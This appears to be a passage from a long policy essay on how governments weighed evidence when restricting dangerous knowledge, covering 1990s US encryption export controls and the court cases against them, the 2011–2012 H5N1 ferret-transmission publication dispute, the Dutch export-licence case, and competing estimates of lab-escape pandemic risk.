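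Although the industry said the controls were ruining it, only 36 companies replied, and Reinsch concluded that many firms were unwilling or unable to quantify their losses. American products dominated the markets for word processors, databases and other general software, and the controls had so far had little effect there because customers did not choose these products for their encryption. Companies that sold security software were worse off. Weak encryption was not workable in a product whose main purpose was security, so many of these firms sold only in the United States. American firms that sold abroad faced competitors from countries such as Britain, Germany and Israel. Local companies tended to hold a large share of their home markets, partly because of export controls. Sources in about half of the countries thought that the controls had reduced the American share.

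The Department of Commerce (1996) announced that the quality of foreign products varied greatly and that some gave less protection than they advertised. This helped the case for controls, since a badly made foreign program is no substitute for a good American one. But Reinsch also reported that a foreign product labeled "DES" hurt American sales whether or not the label was accurate, because buyers could not check. Weak foreign products could therefore take customers from American companies while the NSA could still read those customers' messages. The industry's complaint about lost sales could be valid even if foreign products were poor and the controls had not failed.

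Three years later, the industry had a larger count of foreign products to cite. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. The count drew on appeals posted to mailing lists, trade publications and web searches. At least 167 of the products used ciphers designed for longer keys than DES.

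About four-fifths of the products surveyed were not evidence that anything stronger than DES was available. The survey also counted products regardless of how many users they had. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality on average, with good and bad ones in both groups. Researchers at NAI Labs, part of an American security company, had bought or downloaded many of the products over the years, but the report gave no test results to support the comparison. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group campaigning against the controls, had paid for part of the work. The NSA's codebreakers were better placed to judge quality, but their agency wanted to keep the controls.

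The individual companies in the survey are more persuasive than the total. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a program that gave 128-bit protection to people whose American browsers supported only 40-bit encryption, a market that existed because of the American rule. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get from Netscape or Microsoft, and by one account it was handling half of Europe's internet banking within about four years. These customers had found an alternative, and the controls had helped create the companies that supplied it.

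### Breaking the exportable keys

Blaze and colleagues found that the protection given by the permitted keys depended on the attacker's budget. The last two rows assume custom-made chips, and the others assume chips that anyone could buy.

| Attacker's budget | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| $300,000 | 24 seconds | 19 days |
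| $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

The seven experts recommended keys of at least 75 bits to protect against a well-funded company or intelligence agency. They assumed that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, or about 13 times in 20 years. Each doubling cancels one bit, so they added 14 bits and rounded up to a minimum of 90 for new systems. They also assumed that attackers would find no shortcut, though they themselves called this assumption rash. According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired them, and they apparently produced the report from a one-day meeting. But anyone could check the arithmetic, so their source of funding mattered less than it did for the market surveys.

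In June 1996 an unsigned paper, apparently from the NSA, circulated in Congress disputing these estimates. It argued that the first machine would typically cost $10 million to develop, that custom chips cost about $1,000 each, not $10, and that heat and wiring would limit the machine's size. Blaze and Diffie replied that the $10 figure came from a manufacturer's quotation, and that wiring hardly mattered because chips searching different keys don't need to communicate and could even be in different cities.

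Meanwhile, people had begun publicly breaking encryption keys. In 1995, two French graduate students broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers at no cost. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. That June, volunteers using spare time on thousands of internet-connected computers found a 56-bit DES key after several months. Government officials found it somewhat reassuring that this had taken so long. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told senators that breaking one message had required 14,000 computers for four months, far beyond the means of a police force.

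The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had already begun building a machine to test the disputed cost of breaking DES. The EFF spent less than $250,000, including design. In July 1998 the machine, which tested about 90 billion keys per second, found a DES key in 56 hours. This was luckier than average, as a search at that speed would take about four and a half days on average. The following January, the machine and a network of volunteers' computers found another key in 22 hours.

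Both sides had been wrong, though not equally. Blaze and colleagues had predicted that a machine with custom chips, costing about the same, would take three hours on average, but the real machine was more than 30 times slower. The whole project, however, cost a fortieth of what the unsigned paper had said development alone would typically cost. In 1996 the National Academies committee had predicted that DES would be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade because only the best-funded organisations could break it, but a small non-profit organisation did so two years later.

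The demonstrations proved less than their publicity suggested. They showed that the keys that companies were allowed to export did not protect customers, which raised *B*, the benefit lost by restricting. But they provided no evidence that exporting stronger keys would do little harm. If anything, people who could no longer rely on weak encryption had more reason to buy the stronger encryption that worried the NSA.

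### What the courts asked the government to prove

Three Americans went to court for the right to share encryption code. Phil Karn, an engineer, had asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers. Officials told him in 1994 that he could, but ruled that a floppy disk containing the same code was a munition.

In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's suit over the export of a disk of encryption code. The arms export statute barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list. On the First Amendment claim, Richey assumed that the code was speech but found that the rule was aimed at what the code did, not at any idea it expressed. The government therefore needed only an important interest and a rule that was not much broader than necessary. Karn argued that restricting the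 disk protected nothing because the code was already available abroad. Richey treated this as a policy question for the President, and the government never had to prove that exporting the disk would do any harm. The appeals court returned the case to him in 1997 after the government changed the rules, and the relaxation of the rules in 2000 ended the dispute before any further ruling on the evidence.

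Daniel Bernstein's challenge in California was more successful. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written a cipher called Snuffle, and officials told him he would need a licence to publish it online. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech, and ruled in December 1996 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. When the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, she reached the same conclusion about the new rules. A federal appeals court upheld her decision two to one in May 1999.

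The majority decided the case without assessing whether Snuffle was dangerous. It applied a test from a 1965 film-censorship case, which requires a licensing system to decide quickly, allow prompt judicial review, and make the government go to court and bear the burden of proof if it wants to suppress something. The export rules had no firm deadline and no judicial review. Under this reasoning, the government would have to prove harm only after it had created a fairer procedure. In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew the ruling in order to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing could take place. Patel dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's work.

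Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1998 a district judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly a device for making a computer do something. In April 2000 another federal appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It applied the more lenient test that Richey had used but took a stricter view of the evidence, requiring the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce them directly and materially.

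That standard covers both *p* and *m*, and it is probably the closest any of these courts came to asking the questions the experts had been arguing about. The judges found that the record did not settle those questions, and they sent the case back for consideration under the new rules. No court later held a trial on whether exporting encryption code caused harm.

### How the limits fell

From 1993 the Clinton administration promoted *key escrow*, later called key recovery, in which a trusted party keeps a copy of each key and the police can get it with a court order. Few people bought the first version, the Clipper chip. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. This first relaxation let companies export 56-bit products for the next two years if they committed to developing key recovery.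 The National Academies committee had recommended this key length but had not made key recovery a condition.

In Executive Order 13026, Clinton also determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that nobody could dispute the facts about foreign availability in public or in court without exposing classified information. The order suspended the export statute's foreign-availability provisions for encryption, so exporters could no longer use evidence of foreign products to challenge the controls under that statute.

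In September 1998, two months after the EFF's demonstration, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without any promise about key recovery. It also allowed stronger encryption for insurers, medical organizations and online retailers. In September 1999 it announced that it would drop key-length limits for most products and, under rules that took effect on January 14, 2000, it began collecting information on what companies sold. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that later became BIS, said that officials would review products before sale and exporters would report afterwards. Sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern would still be subject to licensing.

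The rules were even looser for open source code. Anyone could post encryption source code online without prior review if it was publicly available and carried no licence fee or royalty, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. Knowingly sending it to an embargoed country remained illegal, but posting it where someone there might download it did not count as doing so. A review would have achieved little, since NSA staff could read the published code. The old distinction between code in a book and code on a disk had also become hard to defend. In 1997 volunteers had legally exported the source code of PGP as a printed book, scanned it and put the program on a server in Norway.

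Officials did not publish a ranking of their reasons, so the influence of each kind of evidence has to be inferred from the order of events. The key-breaking demonstrations probably had the clearest effect. They made first the 40-bit limit and then the 56-bit limit indefensible, and the 1998 announcement came soon after the 56-bit demonstration. But they don't explain why the government gave up on limits altogether, because it could have set a higher one. In December 1998 it had agreed with 32 other countries on a 64-bit limit for mass-market products.

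The changes in 1999 were mostly political and commercial. More than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to abolish most of the controls. A rival Senate bill would have let companies export strong encryption as soon as foreign products matched it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, committees approved bills in both chambers, but neither went further. France abandoned its strict controls in January and Germany declared in June that it would not restrict encryption, which ended most of the hope that allies would require key recovery. Bernstein's victory in May threatened the licensing system.

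Hoffman and colleagues published their survey while this was happening. It gave the bills' supporters a number to quote, but the government had known since 1995 that foreign firms were selling encryption, and had already decided that foreign availability did not matter legally. It is hard to find a decision that the survey changed, and the case studies had little visible effect either. No new public evidence between 1997 and 1999 showed that the harm to police or intelligence would be smaller than Freeh had claimed. The government relaxed the rules because the restriction was failing and its costs were rising, so *m* had fallen and *B* had grown, while *p* and *H* had not changed. The classified briefings may have included other evidence, perhaps that the NSA had found other ways to read messages, but the administration did not say so.

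### Whether the predicted harm came

Congress required courts to report how often encryption interfered with criminal wiretaps, starting with the report for 2000. In the early reports, officials encountered encryption in no more than about two dozen wiretaps a year, and it did not prevent them from reading any. The report for 2012 was the first to include failures, with four wiretaps that officials could not decipher. Freeh's prediction was therefore badly wrong about wiretaps for more than a decade after the export rules were relaxed. The figures exclude intelligence work and stored data, and some investigators may not have sought wiretaps that they expected to be useless.

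Police did run into the problem that Denning and Baugh had foreseen, but not until around 2014, when phone makers began encrypting devices automatically. Even then, the size of the problem was uncertain. The FBI claimed that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones in one year, but admitted in 2018 that it had counted many more than once. The correct figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. If the export rules had survived, they might have delayed automatic encryption, though foreign phone makers would have had a strong reason to offer it first.

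Less is known about the effect on intelligence gathering. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA could still read a great deal of encrypted traffic. It had spent heavily on getting around encryption by stealing keys, exploiting badly designed products and persuading companies to weaken them. The agency may still have lost some sources, and it had to pay for the alternatives. Outsiders cannot estimate either the lost intelligence or the added cost.

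The restriction also did harm that few people had predicted. Websites had to support weak keys to work with exported browsers, and many never turned that support off. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could make some modern browsers accept the old export-grade keys on these websites, including the NSA's. By then, breaking such a key cost about $100.

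## Publishing dangerous virus research, 2001–2015

Under President Reagan's 1985 directive, NSDD-189, American officials who feared a piece of university research could either classify it or let the scientists publish it. Three virus papers published in journals made people wonder whether those two options were enough. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported accidentally creating a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. In 2002 a group in New York described building poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without starting from a natural virus. In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919.

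A committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed the mousepox and polio papers in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It recommended that scientists get approval before doing any experiment that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
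- make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one virulent
- make a microbe spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn it into a weapon

The list identifies experiments for review, but it does not measure their risk. The committee wanted existing biosafety committees at about 400 American institutions to review the experiments, and it left publication decisions to scientists and journals. It thought regulating only American researchers would have little effect, because the knowledge and tools had already spread around the world.

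On the committee's advice, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, with up to 25 voting members from fields such as biology, medicine, security and law enforcement. The board could only advise. It endorsed publication of the 1918 paper in 2005, and in 2007 it proposed a national system for overseeing risky research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, when it received two finished manuscripts on bird flu.

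### From ferrets to people

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has devastated poultry flocks. People rarely catch it, and those who do almost always catch it from birds rather than from other people. Before 2011, nobody knew whether it could spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each produced an altered virus that passed between ferrets through the air. Kawaoka's group worked with a milder virus than Fouchier's.

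Researchers first isolated a human influenza virus in 1933, using a ferret. Doherty and Thomas (2012) write in *Dangerous for ferrets* that virologists generally regard ferrets as the best animal model for most aspects of human influenza, including its spread. But a particular virus may still behave differently in ferrets and humans, and nobody could ethically test this one in people.

Fouchier's description of his virus changed. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, he reportedly said it was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus", and that November he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". At a meeting in Washington the following February, he said it did not yet spread like seasonal or pandemic influenza, and that ferrets that caught it through the air did not become severely ill. Cohen (2012) noted the discrepancy in *Surprising Twist in Debate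 Over Lab-Made H5N1* and asked Fouchier about it, but he did not reply.

The data Fouchier presented in Washington came from very few animals. In one test the virus spread to three of four ferrets in neighbouring cages, and in a follow-up it spread to two of two. Of eight ferrets that the researchers infected through the nose, one became severely ill and none died, although very high doses delivered straight into the lungs did kill. Five of the six exposed animals caught the virus, but with so few animals the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The absence of deaths is just as inconclusive, because a virus that killed a fifth of the ferrets it infected would kill none of eight about one time in six. The results supported the claim that H5N1 could become airborne in mammals, but they gave little indication of how fast such a virus would spread or how lethal it would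 be, even in ferrets.

### From recorded deaths to true fatality

By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases of H5N1, of which 340, or 59%, were fatal. Scientists disagreed about how many infections had gone uncounted. Peter Palese, an influenza researcher in New York, objected that the 59% figure included only people ill enough to go to hospital. He and two colleagues pooled surveys of antibodies, which an infection leaves in the blood, and concluded that 1–2% of people exposed to the virus had been infected. That would make the true fatality rate far lower. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and a member of NSABB, replied with a colleague that the blood surveys supported a fatality rate of 30–80%. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* summarises the exchange.

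Palese's argument depended on a large number of missed mild cases. If every death had been recorded, a true fatality rate of 1% would mean 34,000 infections, or about 58 missed for every one confirmed. Any unrecorded deaths would raise the rate.

Some surveys found evidence of many H5N1 infections. *Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Virus in Egypt* describes a survey in which about 2% of the people tested had antibodies, which would mean several hundred thousand infections among Egyptians exposed to poultry. Even if all 340 recorded deaths had been Egyptian, 300,000 infections would put the fatality rate near 0.1%. In Thailand, though, researchers found no sign of mild infections in villagers who lived among infected poultry in places where at least one person had caught the virus. *Seroprevalence of Antibodies to Avian Influenza Virus A (H5N1) among Residents* contrasts this with Hong Kong in 1997,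 where an estimated 10% of poultry workers had antibodies, and suggests that heavier exposure and a different strain might explain the difference.

When so few people test positive, a small false-positive rate can account for all the positive results. A test that wrongly flags 2% of uninfected people would produce the Egyptian figure even if nobody had been infected. The tests can also miss infections, because H5N1 leaves low levels of antibodies that soon fade. Investigators in Vietnam confirmed, by detecting both the virus and antibodies, that one woman had been infected without becoming ill, so such cases do occur, but a single case doesn't show how common they are.

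Later estimates fell between the two positions. *Estimates of epidemiological parameters for H5N1 influenza in humans* cites an analysis that combined case reports with blood surveys and put fatality at 14% for the 1997 Hong Kong outbreak and 33% for a 2006 outbreak in Turkey, with wide margins of error. Both estimates are well below 59% but several times higher than the 2–3% usually given for the 1918 pandemic.

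Knowing exactly how deadly the bird virus was would not have settled how deadly an airborne version would be. Fouchier argued that most people would have some protection from past seasonal influenza, as ferrets had in one of his experiments. Osterholm answered that no data beyond that animal model supported this, and that plenty of human experience contradicted it. He had a point, since many of the people H5N1 killed must have had seasonal influenza before.

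The dispute over the fatality rate probably mattered less to the decision than the attention it got suggests. If a pandemic infected three in ten of the seven billion people then alive, a fatality rate of 1% would mean 21 million deaths, and a rate of 59% would mean more than a billion. *H*, the harm if the worst happened, was enormous either way. It was more important to know whether the papers would help somebody make such a virus, and whether withholding the details would stop them.

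### Why the board wanted to withhold the details

In December 2011 NSABB unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions of both papers without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would set up a way to send the full versions to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need. The board worried mainly about misuse, and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories.

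The members explained their reasoning in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They described the potential harm as being of "unusually high magnitude" and judged that it exceeded the benefits of full publication. They gave no probability, and they described the possible attacker only as some person, organization or government. That description covers both a state with a good virology laboratory, which might need little help from the papers, and a lone amateur, who might not be able to use them. The members said the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the attacker's intentions and abilities and on how prepared the public was.

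Board members also admitted that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences. They were in effect trying to create a category between classified and unrestricted research after the experiments were finished. David Fidler, a specialist in international law, complained in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it." The board had no legal power over the papers, but the authors and journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 influenza researchers began a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which eventually lasted about a year.

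The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to Geneva in February to read both papers, in full and in redacted form, under tight security. They preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. They agreed that redaction would not work for these papers because nobody had a practical way to decide who should get the details, deliver them to many countries and keep them confidential. Some added that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. If so, *m*, the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent, was small for the attackers most able to use the information. The group were mostly influenza researchers, who had an interest in the answer, but their practical objections could still be right.

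### Why the board reversed itself

The government reconvened NSABB on March 29 and 30, 2012. The board received revised manuscripts, presentations by Fouchier and Kawaoka, unpublished information on how the virus was spreading and evolving in nature, and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

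According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded the papers were not "immediately enabling", meaning that nobody could soon misuse them to endanger the public. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Members thought new information from the field made the findings more useful to health officials watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding health information from the places most at risk.

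The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's paper *was* immediately enabling. To them, his altered virus appeared as lethal as its natural parent, which was known to be very dangerous to people. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, and officials looking for Fouchier's mutations might miss more important ones. In any case, existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

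Osterholm, one of the six, complained to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by the centre he directed, reported his charge that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers likely to produce a vote for publication. He said that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves, and that nobody from frontline surveillance had appeared to test the claim that the data would help surveillance. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had heard, partly because it ignored researchers who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

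Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, denied that the agency had wanted any particular outcome. *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports her reply that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda, that surveillance experts did attend, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. Outsiders cannot judge the briefing because it remains secret. Osterholm's complaint about the technical experts is easier to assess. Patterson replied that the board's own members were impartial experts, which only partly answers it.

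The new evidence alone does not explain the reversal well. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had paid for both studies, said the revisions were "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about clarifying the old data. Seven board members told *Science* in early March that Fouchier's clarifications had not, at first sight, changed their views. Kawaoka had said publicly in January that his virus did not kill ferrets, yet the board went from unanimously opposing full publication of his paper to unanimously supporting it. The unpublished information from the field may account for some of that change.

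By March, the board had also lost the option of redaction, which it had chosen in December. Officials had concluded that they could not set up a secure way to share the details quickly, if at all. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that members in effect had to choose between full publication and none. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said "they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency was willing to take it on.

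Under the break-even rule, losing the option to redact could change a member's vote without changing their view of the danger. Redaction was supposed to have a small *B*, the benefit lost by restricting, because health officials would still get the details. Suppressing a paper entirely would deprive them too, so a member would need to see a much larger risk to support it. The change in evidence probably influenced some members, especially on how lethal the viruses were, but losing the option to redact would have pushed the board towards publication even without it.

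The board had also moved towards a higher standard of proof. In December the members had asked whether the harm exceeded the benefits. In March they presumed openness and would restrict publication only if someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or if the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. Under the first test, a member who thought misuse was possible but distant would vote to publish.

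The NIH director accepted the recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No public evidence connects either paper to an attack or an accident, although such a connection might be hard to trace. Fouchier had told the board that he already had a further result, not in his manuscript, and Osterholm expected it to raise the same problem. Debate in the United States moved on to whether the government should fund such experiments at all, and led to a funding pause in 2014.

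### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government, which had learned of the problem from the American debate, had less power over publication than it wanted. According to the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the government saw an export licence as the only instrument available. European Union rules on dual-use exports covered technology connected with certain dangerous viruses, and officials argued that sending the manuscript to a journal in Washington was an export. American export rules exclude research intended for publication, but the European rules exempted basic scientific research, defined as work not aimed primarily at a practical objective.

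Fouchier said that his work was basic research and therefore exempt, and that the demand was censorship. In mid-April 2012 he announced that he would submit the paper without a licence, which could bring up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He applied for the licence under protest on April 24, as GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012) reported, and the government granted it within days. The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that he had never needed one.

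Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, pointed out in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had at other times described the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Such practical uses were the best argument in Washington for publishing the paper, but in the Netherlands they were a reason to deny the exemption. Van der Bruggen also wondered whether much purely basic research still exists in the life sciences, since scientists now think about applications from the start.

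In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the judges held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and therefore went beyond basic research. They said courts should interpret exceptions to the export rules strictly and scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work qualified. The judges' idea of a practical goal is hard to limit, because most experiments try to make something happen. Fouchier said he had made the virus airborne to understand how it could spread among mammals.

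Under this ruling, the scientist had to show that the exemption applied. If he could not, and the rules covered the technology, he needed a licence. The government did not first have to prove that publication would help anyone cause harm. It could weigh that risk after he applied, as it apparently did when it approved the paper.

An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether the research was basic. It held that the lower court should never have heard the dispute, because Erasmus had already received the licence and so had no case. A scientist who wanted a ruling would have to bring the case before applying for a licence, or after a refusal, and might wait years to publish. The courts also left it unclear whether a scientist would need a licence to publish in a Dutch journal that foreigners could read online, or to describe results at a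 conference abroad, as Fouchier had done in Malta.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent, independent commission to advise scientists on such questions during their research. The government rejected this in October 2014, saying that its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. It also believed the outcome in court vindicated its approach, although the only judgment endorsing its reading of the exemption no longer stood. According to van der Bruggen, those involved generally believed that Dutch scientists still had to ask for a licence.

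## Putting numbers on risky virus research, 2014–2026

After the two bird flu papers were published, Americans debating such experiments worried mainly about an accident. One infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, even if the research was never published or misused. Two estimates of this risk that appeared within a few months of each other differed by a factor of millions, although accidents had seemed easier to estimate than misuse because laboratories have records of past accidents and there are no such records of attackers' intentions.

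### The 2014 pause

*Gain-of-function research* literally means any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, which covers a lot of ordinary microbiology. In this dispute, the term meant experiments that might make a dangerous virus more infectious or more lethal. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reported that 22 virologists had announced plans to make H7N9, another deadly bird flu, spread through the air between mammals. No international rules existed for deciding whether such experiments should go ahead.

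In the summer of 2014, three mishaps at federal laboratories came to light. A laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had potentially exposed dozens of the agency's staff to live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed. Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to government poultry researchers, whose chickens died. A scientist clearing out a cold room on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

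On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, citing recent safety incidents at federal facilities. None of the incidents involved gain-of-function research, and nobody fell ill. The pause covered work that might be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful, or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The government asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Although the accidents were poor evidence about engineered viruses, they were good evidence about laboratory safety. Supporters of the experiments relied on skilled people in well-equipped buildings to keep the viruses in, and the CDC, where some of the accidents happened, was about as skilled and well equipped as anyone.

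A government can stop funding research without proving anything in court. In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that the burden of proof should fall on the researchers. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. Under the Code, they wrote, an experiment that endangers lives must offer benefits that offset the risk and that no safer method could provide. The Code's drafters were thinking of experimental subjects, who can at least refuse to take part, unlike people who might catch an escaped virus.

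### Once in a thousand years, or once in 33 billion

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity research centre, published their estimate in December 2014. They multiplied the yearly chance of an infection among a laboratory's workers by the chance that such an infection starts a pandemic and by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

The infection rate came from reports to the CDC. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories reported 639 releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of the reports described infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year.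 In models of an escaped influenza virus, the chance of worldwide spread from one infected worker ranged from 5% to 60%.

Multiplying these gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary by Daniel Rozell in which such a pandemic kills between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, which works out to an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. The lower figure is odd because it combines the smallest death toll with the highest probability. Using the lowest probability would give 200. A second set of records, from the NIH's own infectious-disease institute, led to a higher estimate of 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths per worker per year.

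Ron Fouchier, whose airborne H5N1 had started the dispute, replied in 2015. He began with the same infection data but argued that they did not reflect conditions in his Rotterdam laboratory, where staff handled the virus in sealed cabinets, wore respirators, and had access to vaccines and antiviral drugs. After allowing for these safeguards, he calculated that his work would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years.

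The table compares the two calculations. The figures in the right-hand column come from working backwards from Fouchier's result, keeping Lipsitch and Inglesby's values for the chance of spread and the death toll.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, worked backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Infected worker, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1.7 billion to 1 in 20 billion |
| Chance that one infection starts a pandemic | 5–60% | 5–60% |
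| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million to 1.4 billion | 2 million to 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 200 to 1.4 million | 0.00006 to 0.04 |

Some of Fouchier's precautions, such as antiviral drugs, would also make an infected worker less likely to pass the virus on, so the true split between the first two rows differs from the one shown. Whatever the split, the safeguards together have to cut the risk by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million. Nearly the whole gap between the two estimates comes from the judgement of how much the safeguards reduce the risk, and none of it comes from the death toll.

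No laboratory's safety record could support a factor that large, because a laboratory with a 10% chance of an infection each year would still have about a one-in-eight chance of going 20 years without one. A figure that small can only come from multiplying the assumed effects of several safeguards. Seven precautions that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten million only if their failures are unrelated. Failures can be related, as the CDC's contaminated sample shows. The poultry researchers did not know it contained H5N1, so they had no reason to take the precautions that H5N1 requires. If a failure like that infected a worker once in a million laboratory-years, Fouchier's figure would be more than a thousand times too low.

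Lipsitch and Inglesby rejected his figure in a published reply, but their own calculation has weaknesses too. It rests on only four infections, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. None of the four was influenza, and most of the laboratories probably took fewer precautions than Fouchier's. The top of their range also assumes a virus that spreads like pandemic flu and kills most of the people it infects, which even Fouchier's ferret experiments had not shown. Still, if careful work made an infection a hundred times less likely than they assumed, the expected toll would be between 2 and 14,000 deaths per laboratory-year, and a funder would want to see some benefit from the research.

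The history of accidents also makes an estimate of billions of years hard to believe. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, all within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. The total number of deaths was modest. The paper also cites a count of 14 laboratories working on airborne bird flu in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would cause a pandemic every 70 to 700 years. Natural pandemics have occurred every 20 to 25 years since 1918, though none involved a virus as deadly as the worst in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

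### Gryphon Scientific's ratios

During the pause, the NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm, for an independent assessment of about a thousand pages, which appeared in final form in 2016. Gryphon's analysts broke laboratory work into steps and identified what could go wrong, such as a spill, a torn glove or a failed air filter. They simulated how often these failures would release a virus and used epidemic models to estimate how far it would spread. They then compared the estimated risk from each altered virus with the risk from its natural parent in the same laboratory.

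Gryphon mostly reported ratios because it lacked good data on how often people in high-containment laboratories make mistakes. If an altered strain is twice as likely as its parent to escape control and kills three times as many people when it does, it is six times as risky, whatever the accident rate. Even analysts who disagreed as badly as Lipsitch and Fouchier could accept that. But a sixfold increase could mean six deaths per million years or six million, and a funder needs to know which. The comparison also treats work with the natural virus as acceptable, which nobody had established.

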